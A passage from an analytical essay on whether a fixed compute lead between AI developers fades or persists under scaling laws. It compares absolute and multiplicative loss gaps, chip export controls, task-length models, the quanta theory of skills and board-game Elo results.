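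where D′ is the number of derived tokens and η is how much each is worth compared with a fresh one. The first repeats are worth nearly as much as new text. As D′ grows, η falls so fast that the total contribution ηD′ levels off at a ceiling of R* × D. However long training goes on, the text is never worth more than 1 + R* times its actual length.

At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give an R* for repetition of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 2 for one with 3 billion. For a trillion-parameter model trained on 16 trillion tokens, R* would be about 0.2. Endless repetition would then lower the second floor only from 0.031 to about 0.029 nats. For a given collection of text, the fitted ceiling for repetition hardly depends on model size, so both developers would get the same small benefit and their losses would still converge.

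Paraphrasing data worked better than repeating it for small models, but Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters when fresh data are plentiful. Their paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a much stronger one might write more useful text. The extrapolation is also rough. When they fitted the formula to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the others, the typical error was about 8% of the loss, which is several times the gap in total loss between our leader and follower.

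### Do chip export controls delay a rival or hold it back for good?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the restrictions raised the costs and uncertainty of AI development in China, and that developers there responded with models that need less compute. In January 2026 the United States loosened the rules for exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to eligible Chinese buyers, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes. In the formula, controls raise r, and more efficient models offset part of the increase.

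*Meek Models* argues that because the gap shrinks, restricting compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" during which large developers are far ahead and regulators can concentrate on them. After that, governments would need either much more capacity to monitor AI systems or regulation of data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

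The same research group qualified this a year later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect of controls depends on how one measures capability. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, a restricted country eventually catches up, and controls are "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". This requires the country's effective compute to keep growing exponentially, though it can grow more slowly than the leader's. If the measure has no upper limit, controls can make the gap last.

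The best reply is that "delay" undersells what happens in these models. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, with 10²⁶ FLOP against 10²⁵. The leader's raw compute grows 5× a year, controls hold the follower's growth to 2.5×, and both get 2.8× from algorithms. Under the refit, five years of this look as follows:

| | Absolute gap | Multiplicative gap | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
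| Now | 0.032 | 1.51 | 10 months |
| After five years with controls | 0.011 | 2.80 | 26 months |
| After five years if both grow 5× | 0.003 | 1.51 | 10 months |

Under the controls, the absolute gap falls by two thirds, but it is still more than three times what it would have been without them. The follower also falls another three months behind every year for as long as the controls slow its growth.

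The evidence on algorithms strengthens this reply. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. If the best methods bring large gains only at large scale, as the LSTM experiments suggest, a restricted developer also gets less than 2.8× a year from algorithms. It may not even discover those methods, because they show little benefit in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress for this reason, and Forethought infers that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied.

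As long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing and it doesn't run out of text, it eventually reaches every loss that the leader has reached. For a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon, the controls therefore delay the follower rather than stop it. In the example above, the delay is longer the later the leader crosses the threshold. Other countries and individuals may not have to wait for their own compute to catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

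## When is the absolute gap the right measure of capability?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the leader's advantage in ability vanishes as the absolute gap does. They speculate that most capabilities are monotonic functions of loss, meaning that a lower loss never makes a model less capable. Their conclusion also requires small differences in loss to have small effects on ability. If an ability could instead improve without limit as the loss approached its floor, two models with almost the same loss could still differ greatly in that ability.

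### Four bytes per thousand tokens

A small absolute gap adds only a trivial amount of storage. With the leader at 10²⁷ FLOP and a tenfold compute ratio, the refit gives a gap of 0.021 nats per token. The leader needs 335 bytes to store a text of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), and the follower needs 339.

The argument for convergence is sound for storage, because every nat takes up the same disk space no matter how much reducible loss the models have left.

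But those four bytes also mean that the leader gave the text more than a billion times the probability that the follower did, because a difference of about 2% per token compounds over a thousand tokens. Whether 0.021 nats is negligible therefore depends on how much text a task involves and whether small differences add up across it.

### How much text does it take to tell two models apart?

Gundlach and colleagues ask how much human text an ideal observer would have to read to tell which of two models predicts it better. They use a *sequential probability ratio test*, a 1940s statistical method in which the observer stops reading as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

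The observer sees the probability each model gave to every token. After each token, the observer divides the leader's probability by the follower's and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. If the leader gave the token 30% and the follower gave it 25%, the total rises by ln 1.2, or 0.18. If the follower gave the token a higher probability than the leader did, the total falls. For a 5% chance of error, the observer picks the leader when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the follower when it reaches −2.94.

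On average, the total rises by the absolute gap with each token. When the observer stops, it is at 2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average is

0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65.

Dividing this by the average rise per token gives

expected number of tokens = 2.65 / absolute gap.

For a tenfold compute ratio, the refit gives:

| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Absolute gap | Expected number of tokens |
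|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.048 | 55 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.032 | 83 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.021 | 126 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.014 | 189 |

The number of tokens the observer needs grows without limit, so the models become harder to tell apart. But doubling that number takes 49 times the compute, and 126 tokens is only a paragraph of about 95 words. For the observer to need 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book, the leader would have to train with about 10⁴³ FLOP.

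The 5% error rate is exact only if one of the two models generated the text, and human text comes from neither. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the running total fluctuates more, so the observer needs stronger evidence. A rough calculation then gives about five times as many tokens, or 270 with the leader at 10²⁵ FLOP and 620 at 10²⁷, which is still only about a page.

### The direct approach

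The token count builds on a method that compares a model with people instead of with another model. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this method, which they call the *direct approach*, to look for an upper limit on the compute needed to train a model that could do human work. It assumes that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be distinguished from a competent human's. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a code repository. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote it, the AI can program. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can be very good at Go while playing quite unlike a human.

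Barnett and Besiroglu measure a model by how much of its output a judge needs, on average, to tell it from an expert's. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end in fewer moves. Human judges need more output than an ideal observer would, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal observer's amount by a *slowdown factor*. Nobody had measured this factor, and their guesses range from about 10 to 290.

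The ideal count here depends on the model's own reducible loss, not on the gap between two models. With a slowdown factor of 50 and the same 5% error, the refit gives:

| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to detect the leader's model | Tokens needed to detect the follower's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 930 |
| 10²⁷ | 3,200 | 2,100 |

The leader's text always passes as human for 1.51 times as many tokens as the follower's. Between the two rows, the absolute gap in loss falls by more than half, but the leader's advantage in length grows from about 470 tokens to 1,100. If a job required 3,000 tokens of convincing work, the leader's model at 10²⁷ FLOP could do it and the follower's couldn't.

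The same statistics therefore support either gap, depending on the question. The absolute gap determines how easily an observer can tell which model better predicts human-written text. The multiplicative gap compares how long each model can write before a judge notices that the text isn't human-written, which is closer to what an employer wants to know.

### Test scores with a ceiling

Test scores give the argument for convergence more support. Gundlach and colleagues fitted scores on MMLU, the exam-style test, to loss with an S-shaped curve called a *sigmoid*:

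score = A / (1 + e^(−k(L − x₀))) + b.

L is the loss, x₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k, which is negative because scores rise as loss falls, sets how steep the curve is. The lowest possible score is b, and the highest is A + b. The team didn't measure the losses but calculated them from each model's size and amount of training data with the Chinchilla formula, so the fit ignores any other differences in how developers trained the models.

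On this curve, the leader's advantage in score is small while both models are mostly guessing, then becomes large, then shrinks as both approach the ceiling.

The scores would converge if score is any smooth function of loss with a bounded slope. Suppose a 0.01-nat reduction in loss never raises a test score by more than 4 points. For a tenfold compute ratio, the gap in scores can't exceed 19 points when the leader is at 10²⁵ FLOP, 8 points at 10²⁷ or 6 points at 10²⁸. Fogelson and colleagues prove convergence for any score with an upper limit, which is a more general result because it doesn't involve loss. But their theorem doesn't give a date for convergence, and they warn that the gap can widen for a long time first.

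Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict scores from the training budget without first predicting loss. They found that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law. Under such a law, both developers' accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows, so the gap in scores closes here too.

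A task that needs several correct answers in a row keeps the leader ahead for longer. Gundlach and colleagues model this by raising the single-question score to the power p, the number of correct answers required. Suppose the follower scores 70% on single questions and the leader 78%. Their chances of getting five in a row are 17% and 29%, so the 8-point gap becomes 12 points. Later they score 79.0% and 79.8%, which gives them chances of 30.8% and 32.4%. The gap on single questions has shrunk to a tenth of its former size, but the gap on five in a row has shrunk only to about an eighth.

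In the paper's results, the largest gap also shrinks as p rises, mostly because the fit has a ceiling of 80%. The paper uses that ceiling because no model in its data scored higher. Even a model at the ceiling would get five in a row only 33% of the time. With a ceiling near 100%, the effect would be weaker, and over hundreds of steps the error rate per step would matter more than the score.

For some abilities, the error rate follows the same kind of formula as loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite a fit for image classifiers in which the error rate approaches 9%, and the excess over 9% is proportional to compute to the power −0.35. At a fixed compute ratio, each tenfold increase in both budgets cuts the gap between the two error rates by 55%. A business that sorts photographs loses money on each wrong label, so it should care about this gap rather than the ratio of avoidable errors.

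### Is a nat always worth the same?

The best evidence for a constant value comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026), which analyzes 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, corrected for differences in tokens, and compared it with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A linear function of loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in the index. If the relationship really is linear, a gap of 0.02 nats is worth the same number of points at any loss.

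However, over a limited range of losses, a straight line can look much like a curve that steepens near the irreducible loss, so a good linear fit to 19 models is weak evidence about what happens when much less reducible loss remains.

The release date also matters a lot. At equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as it did for the best open models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of a larger difference between two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain. An absolute gap of zero therefore doesn't guarantee equal ability unless developers train their models equally well after pretraining.

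### Rare tokens that matter a lot

An average over all tokens can hide a large difference on a few of them. Suppose one token in 140 is the answer to a calculation. The leader gives the right answer a probability of 95%, the follower gives it 5%, and the two models are equally good at everything else. Their losses on the answers differ by ln 19, or 2.94 nats. Averaged over all the tokens, the difference is 2.94/140 = 0.021 nats, the same as the refit's gap at 10²⁷ FLOP.

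The gap of 0.021 nats could therefore mean that the leader is 2% better on every token, or that only the leader can do arithmetic. Even in the second case, an ideal observer would need well over a hundred tokens to tell the models apart, because it has to wait for a calculation to come up. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a small set of tokens, and that tiny differences in overall loss may correspond to large differences in capability.

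One reply is to test the models on text where the important tokens are common. On a test consisting only of answers to calculations, the gap in this example would be 2.94 nats, which is large enough to notice easily.

The average gap also limits how large a hidden difference can be. If the leader is at least as good as the follower on every kind of token, the gap on a kind that makes up a share f of the text is at most the average gap divided by f. For a kind that makes up one token in 140, the limit is about 2.9 nats with the leader at 10²⁷ FLOP and 2.0 at 10²⁸. The limit keeps falling as compute grows, so the follower eventually catches up on any particular skill. But for a skill that affects one token in a million, the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP is 21,000 nats, which is too large to be useful. If the leader keeps learning rarer skills, there may always be something important that only its model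 can do.

OpenAI's own figures show that large changes in ability can accompany small changes in loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives Pachocki's loss figures of about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76, only about 0.15 nats below GPT-4, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

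Those losses are for OpenAI's code, so they can't be compared directly with the refit's gaps. Pretraining also didn't produce all of the improvement. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and reasoning. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, it is hard to be confident that the next 0.02 nats will be unimportant.

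### When the test is too easy

Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to level off, even if the models keep getting better at harder work. Shukla (2025) overlooks this in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. Shukla fits a sigmoid to MMLU-Pro scores and finds that they level off near 95%, with ten times the compute adding only one or two percentage points past a certain point. Shukla concludes that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

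The calculation uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla paper that is the exponent for model size, and the one for compute is about 0.155. The conclusion wouldn't hold even with the right exponent, because the last few points on a test of known questions can't show how well a model would do on unsolved ones. OpenAI's models were producing new mathematics within a year of the essay.

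Gundlach and colleagues concede that models may converge on a saturated test more because the task is narrow than because the models are equally intelligent. But sometimes a user only needs a narrow task done. Fogelson and colleagues use the example of chess, where engines may keep improving for many orders of magnitude of compute, but a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion. Someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a better engine.

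They also compare two software engineers who use AI agents. One has an agent write code in pieces of a fixed size and checks each piece. As the success rate approaches 100%, this engineer notices less and less difference between the leader's model and the follower's. The other hands over longer tasks whenever the models improve, and continues to benefit from the better one. The objection about easy tests applies only to the second engineer.

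### Contests

In a contest, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. The leader wins it every time, even if the runner-up's score is almost identical, so the gap in revenue stays at the full value of the contract as the gap in performance tends to zero.

Two models can come to do almost equally well against other opponents in a game while one keeps its advantage over the other. In a standard model of competition, each player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments with board games such as Hex and Connect Four in which strength grew as a power of training compute. If it grew as the square root, a model trained with ten times its rival's compute would win 76% of games between them, however large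 both compute budgets became. With enough compute, both would beat any fixed opponent almost every time.

Such growth can't continue forever in a game that has a perfect strategy and allows draws. Gundlach and colleagues note that the returns to compute may diminish as players approach perfect play. Luck also weakens the objection, because a slightly better model wins only slightly more often when chance mostly decides the outcome.

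The effect of an absolute gap also depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose two traders bet on each next token at the same odds, each dividing all their money among the possible tokens in proportion to their model's probabilities. With a gap of 0.021 nats, the trader with the better model would typically be 23% ahead after ten tokens and more than a billion times richer after a thousand. For any fixed number of bets, this advantage shrinks to nothing as the gap approaches zero. But if the traders continue until one is nearly bankrupt, a smaller gap only makes the contest longer.

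### Tasks that suit the absolute gap

The absolute gap is the right measure when the work stays the same as models improve and each additional error does about the same harm. Compressing text fits this description exactly. Next-word suggestion on a phone keyboard comes close, because with a slightly worse model the user has to tap a few more times per page. Sorting photographs, routing customers' emails and answering a fixed set of factual questions also qualify, if no single mistake is disastrous.

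The absolute gap also suits some ways of combining a large model with a small one. In *speculative sampling*, the small model drafts most of the tokens, and the large model replaces the ones it would not have produced. Gundlach and colleagues expect this technique to become more common as models of different sizes make increasingly similar predictions. The small model only has to match the large one on most tokens, so it doesn't matter much if the remaining differences are on the hardest ones.

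For all these tasks, a buyer can reasonably choose the follower's model once its extra errors cost less than the difference in price. That stops being true if the buyer gives models harder work as they improve. A company that starts by having a model route its emails may later want it to investigate complaints and negotiate refunds, and the small gap in routing errors is then a poor guide to which model to use.

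## When is the multiplicative gap the right measure of capability?

The multiplicative gap is the better measure when people give models harder work as they improve. With a tenfold compute ratio, the follower always has 1.51 times the leader's reducible loss under the refit. If mistakes are proportional to reducible loss, the follower also makes about 1.51 times as many mistakes, which can affect which jobs it finishes.

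### Adding noise to the text

Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. If the tokens come evenly from their vocabulary of 50,257, no model can do better on them than ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats each. Here is what happens to a text of 1,000 tokens when we add 100 random ones, with the leader at 10²⁵ FLOP and the follower at 10²⁴:

| | Original text | With random tokens |
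|---|---|---|
| Leader's total loss (nats) | 1,912 | 2,994 |
| Follower's total loss (nats) | 1,960 | 3,042 |
| Follower's total is higher by | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Absolute gap over the whole text (nats) | 48 | 48 |
| Multiplicative gap | 1.51 | 1.51 |

The models are as capable as before, but the percentage difference between their total losses has dropped by a third. Ordinary text also contains noise, such as the name a novelist picks for a minor character, so percentages of total loss are a poor measure of capability there too.

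Kaplan's team concluded that the distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might greatly improve a model's abilities. But the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer either of our two gaps, because the noise changes neither. (The absolute gap per token falls from 0.048 to 0.044, but only because it is averaged over more tokens.) To choose between them, we need to know how a given ability depends on the reducible loss.

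### Long tasks

If a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability (1 − ε)^H. Setting this equal to q and solving for H gives

H = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks hide progress. To complete 10 steps half the time, a model has to get 93.3% of its steps right. For 20 steps it needs 96.6%, and for 40 steps 98.3%. Each doubling of task length takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

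Fogelson and colleagues connect ε to the loss. Suppose a step requires T particular tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of e^(−R), where R is its reducible loss. It gets the whole step right with probability e^(−RT), so

ε = 1 − e^(−RT) ≈ RT.

The error rate per step is then proportional to the reducible loss, and the leader can complete tasks r^γ times as long as the follower can. If the leader fails 1% of steps at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold compute ratio gives:

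| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Leader's steps at 50% success | Follower's steps at 50% success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1.00% | 1.51% | 69 | 46 | 23 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.66% | 1.00% | 104 | 69 | 35 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.44% | 0.66% | 157 | 104 | 53 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.29% | 0.44% | 237 | 157 | 80 |

If each step replaces six minutes of human work, the leader's advantage grows from 2.3 hours to 8 hours. Over the same range, the absolute gap in loss falls from 0.048 to 0.014 nats.

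The multiplicative gap can also matter for short tasks if mistakes become more damaging. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of harmful behaviour by AI systems, where the share of bad actions may fall while each one does more damage, because more capable models can take actions with larger effects. In the refit, error rates fall by 25% a year when compute grows 5× a year. If the average damage per error rises by 33% a year, the follower's extra errors do the same total damage every year. If it rises faster, that total grows.

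### Errors that depend on each other

The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to fail at every step, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Five of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, failed more than half the time within 15 turns, and the larger models stayed accurate for much longer than the smaller ones.

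Models also made more mistakes per turn as the task went on. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the models were wrong at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters did well with a long history of correct answers, but they too got worse after seeing errors, while models that reason at length before answering did not.

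This effect doesn't change how long a model lasts before its first mistake, because until then its context contains no mistakes. It matters for tasks where a model could recover from a mistake, and it probably hurts the follower more on those tasks, since the follower usually makes its first mistake earlier.

Data on more realistic work suggest the opposite pattern, with failures becoming rarer as a task goes on. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how often AI agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had earlier proposed a constant failure rate for these data, but gave up that view after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

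q = e^(−h × t^k).

Here h sets how often the agent fails, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, so the progress came from lower failure rates throughout the task.

Solving for t gives t = (−ln q / h)^(1/k). If the follower's failure rate is 1.51 times the leader's at every point in a task, the leader can complete tasks 1.51^(1/k) times as long at the same success rate q. With k = 0.6, they are 2.0 times as long, rather than 1.51. This ratio is still the same at every scale and for every q, as long as both developers' models have the same k.

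The lengths themselves are much less certain when a job requires high reliability. If a model completes 10-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate implies that it would complete 9-minute tasks 99% of the time. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 reduces that length to about 31 seconds. Ord adds that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull does, but gives a length at 99% success that is 20 times the Weibull's.

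Models can also notice and repair their mistakes. If both developers' models repair 90% of them, each can complete tasks ten times as long as it could without repairs, and the ratio between their task lengths stays at 1.51. But if the leader's model repairs 95% and the follower's 90%, the ratio doubles to 3.0.

### From loss to errors

An error rate proportional to reducible loss makes sense for steps with only one right answer. When several continuations are acceptable, the error rate may instead be proportional to the square root of the reducible loss.

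The coin from the first section lands heads 70% of the time. Raising a model's probability for heads from 60% to 65% halves its error, from 10 percentage points to 5, but cuts its reducible loss to about a quarter, from 0.0216 to 0.0056 nats.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that a model and the true distribution give to any event differ by at most √(R/2), where R is the model's reducible loss on that prediction. For the coin, the limits are 10.4 and 5.3 percentage points, and the actual differences are very close to them.

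If the error rate per step follows the square root, the ratio of task lengths for a tenfold compute lead is still constant, at √1.51, or 1.23. In the earlier example, the difference in length would grow from 13 steps to 24, instead of from 23 to 80, as the leader goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

A more serious problem is that error rates may have a floor. A perfect predictor of human text would make the mistakes that people make, so a model's reducible loss can fall to zero while its error rate doesn't. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the leader's initial 1% error rate are human mistakes, and the rest is proportional to reducible loss. No model can then complete more than about 350 steps half the time. The leader's advantage in task length peaks at 35 steps, when the leader has about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and then shrinks towards zero.

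Developers can get below this floor by using reinforcement learning to train models to succeed at tasks instead of imitating people. This can have a much larger effect than a compute lead. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add many numbers in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning version, handled over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If length were proportional to C^0.178, the fivefold gap between those two would require more than 8,000 times the compute, so most of the difference must have come from something else.

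### Skills that only the leader has

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why loss follows a power law. It supposes that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

Number the skills in that order, and suppose that skill k helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+z)). A model that has learned the first n skills pays a fixed number of extra nats on every token that needs a later one. Adding up those tokens gives

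reducible loss ∝ n^(−z),

so the number of skills is proportional to the reducible loss to the power −1/z. The follower's reducible loss is r^γ times the leader's, and therefore

leader's skills / follower's skills = r^(γ/z).

A fixed compute lead gives the same ratio of skills at any scale of compute. In the simplest version of the model, every skill takes up the same number of parameters, which makes z equal to α, or 0.348 in the refit. A tenfold compute lead then gives the leader 3.26 times as many skills, because its optimal model is 3.26 times as large.

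Suppose, for illustration, that the follower has 1,000 skills at 10²⁴ FLOP and that lacking a skill costs 2 nats on each token that needs it:

| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's skills | Leader's skills | Skills only the leader has | Tokens that need one of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 3,260 | 2,260 | 1 in 42 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,260 | 10,600 | 7,300 | 1 in 63 |
| 10²⁷ | 10,600 | 34,500 | 23,900 | 1 in 94 |
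| 10²⁸ | 34,500 | 112,000 | 78,000 | 1 in 142 |

The number of skills that only the leader has keeps growing, but those skills come up less and less often. The last column is the absolute gap divided by 2 nats, so in this model the absolute gap measures how often the leader's extra skills are useful. The multiplicative gap determines how many times more skills the leader has.

Whether the multiplicative gap is the right measure depends on what rare skills are worth. If a skill's total value is proportional to how often text calls for it, the leader's advantage shrinks with the absolute gap. If every skill has the same total value, the advantage grows with the number of extra skills. Between these cases, the advantage stays constant when a skill's total value is proportional to 1/k. With z = 0.348, this requires a skill needed half as often to be worth about 20% more per use. Diagnosing a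 rare disease easily meets this condition because few people could do it without the model, but spelling an obscure surname probably doesn't.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the same model in support of convergence. They reason that predicting human text takes a limited number of skills, and that larger models are learning ever narrower ones. If the number is limited, the follower eventually learns every skill and the gap closes. The loss curve would not show this in advance, because the loss would follow the same power law until the leader had learned the last skill, and then stop falling.

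The evidence for separate skills is strongest in artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The task frequencies followed a power law, so some tasks were much more common than others. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least common, but the average loss still fell smoothly.

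The pattern is less clear in real language models. The team measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. That could mean that most tokens draw on many skills, or that models don't learn in separate pieces at all. The team says that assuming they do is probably its riskiest assumption.

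They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which of the smallest model's parameters would have to change to predict them better, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the model's loss curve implied −1.08. The two agree within the estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, but an uncertainty that large makes this a weak test.

The model also predicts the wrong exponent for data. With z = 0.348, β should be z/(1+z), or 0.26, but the refit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Choosing z to match the refit's β instead gives z = 0.58, and the leader then has only 2.0 times as many skills. It is therefore more believable that the ratio is constant than that it has any particular value.

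### Games

Board games provide the most direct evidence that a fixed compute ratio can give a lasting advantage, because researchers can let the two models play each other. They usually measure playing strength with *Elo* ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings determines the expected result:

leader's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Adding the same number of points to both ratings doesn't change the odds, which depend only on the difference between the ratings.

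*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The models were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a model learns by playing against itself. Once models had enough compute to beat random play, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rose linearly with log compute, but with a lower slope.

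Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of playing strength, so a straight line in Elo means that strength is a power of compute. With a tenfold compute ratio, the results are:

| Game | Strength is proportional to | Leader's Elo advantage | Leader's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | C^0.55 | 220 | 78% |
| Hex | C^1.3 | about 500 | 95% |

As in the earlier contest example, these scores depend only on the ratio of the two budgets. In a toy game Jones describes, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with ten times as much compute as its opponent wins with probability 10/11, whether the two draw 11 numbers in total or 11 million.

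The advantage ends when the follower also plays perfectly. Perfect play takes very little compute on a 3 × 3 Hex board, but Jones found that it takes seven times as much each time the board gets one cell wider. A leader with ten times the compute can therefore always master a board about 1.2 sizes larger than the follower can. The follower catches up on any fixed board, but never does if the players move to larger boards as they improve.

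These experiments support a constant advantage, but they don't support using loss to measure it. Neumann and Gros found that the networks' loss on positions from a perfect solver predicted playing strength poorly. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, and they generated their own training data, so they could not run out of it. The two papers also disagree on the size of the advantage. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the exponent for Hex was more than twice theirs, though they suggest that the type of game or the network design may be responsible.

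### A rule for any measure

One calculation covers all these cases. Let P be any measure of capability that depends on compute, and plot it against x = ln C. The leader is at x and the follower is at x − ln r, so

gap = P(x) − P(x − ln r).

The follower is always ln r behind the leader on the log-compute axis. The gap in P is ln r times the average slope of the curve between the two developers. If P is linear in log compute, the gap is constant. If the curve is concave, so that it flattens as compute grows, the gap shrinks. If it is convex, so that it steepens, the gap widens.

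For a tenfold compute ratio, the rule gives:

| Measure | How it depends on compute | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with the sign reversed | −E − K × C^(−0.178) | Shrinks to zero |
| Score on a fixed test | Levels off at a ceiling | Eventually shrinks to zero |
| Nines of reliability per step | 0.178 × log₁₀ C, plus a constant | Always 0.18 nines |
| Elo in Connect Four, before perfect play | 220 × log₁₀ C, plus a constant | Always 220 points |
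| Steps completed half the time | Proportional to C^0.178 | Widens, with a ratio of 1.51 |
| Number of skills | Proportional to C^0.51 | Widens, with a ratio of 3.26 |

A success rate can be described by its number of nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if errors are proportional to reducible loss, the number of nines grows in proportion to log compute. Each additional nine takes about 400,000 times as much compute.

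A concave curve closes the gap completely only if its slope tends to zero. If the slope is eventually monotonic, this happens exactly when P grows more slowly than log C, meaning that P / log C tends to zero.

The leader's advantage in task length grows when we measure it in hours but stays constant at 0.59 of a doubling when we measure it in doublings. Sinha and colleagues prefer to measure length in hours, because employers often pay people for their time. On that view, going from 100 hours to 150 is worth fifty times as much as going from 2 hours to 3. Someone who thinks the two improvements are worth about the same should count doublings.

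Task length and Elo also have a practical advantage over the multiplicative gap in loss, since researchers can measure both without estimating E.

### When the budgets grow at different rates

Fogelson and colleagues prove a similar rule for a leader whose compute grows faster than the follower's. Suppose both start with the same compute, and each year the leader's grows b-fold and the follower's a-fold. After t years, their log compute differs by t × ln(b/a), which grows without limit, so the gap also widens on any measure that is linear in log compute. At the growth rates from *Meek Models*, 14× and 3.92× a year, a leader in Connect Four would extend its lead by 120 Elo points every year, whereas at a fixed tenfold compute ratio its lead would stay at 220.

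A measure has a constant gap under these conditions only if it grows as slowly as log log C. The developers' log compute eventually grows in proportion to t × ln b and t × ln a, so the ratio between the two becomes constant. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a constant difference, ln(ln b / ln a), which is 0.66 for these growth rates.

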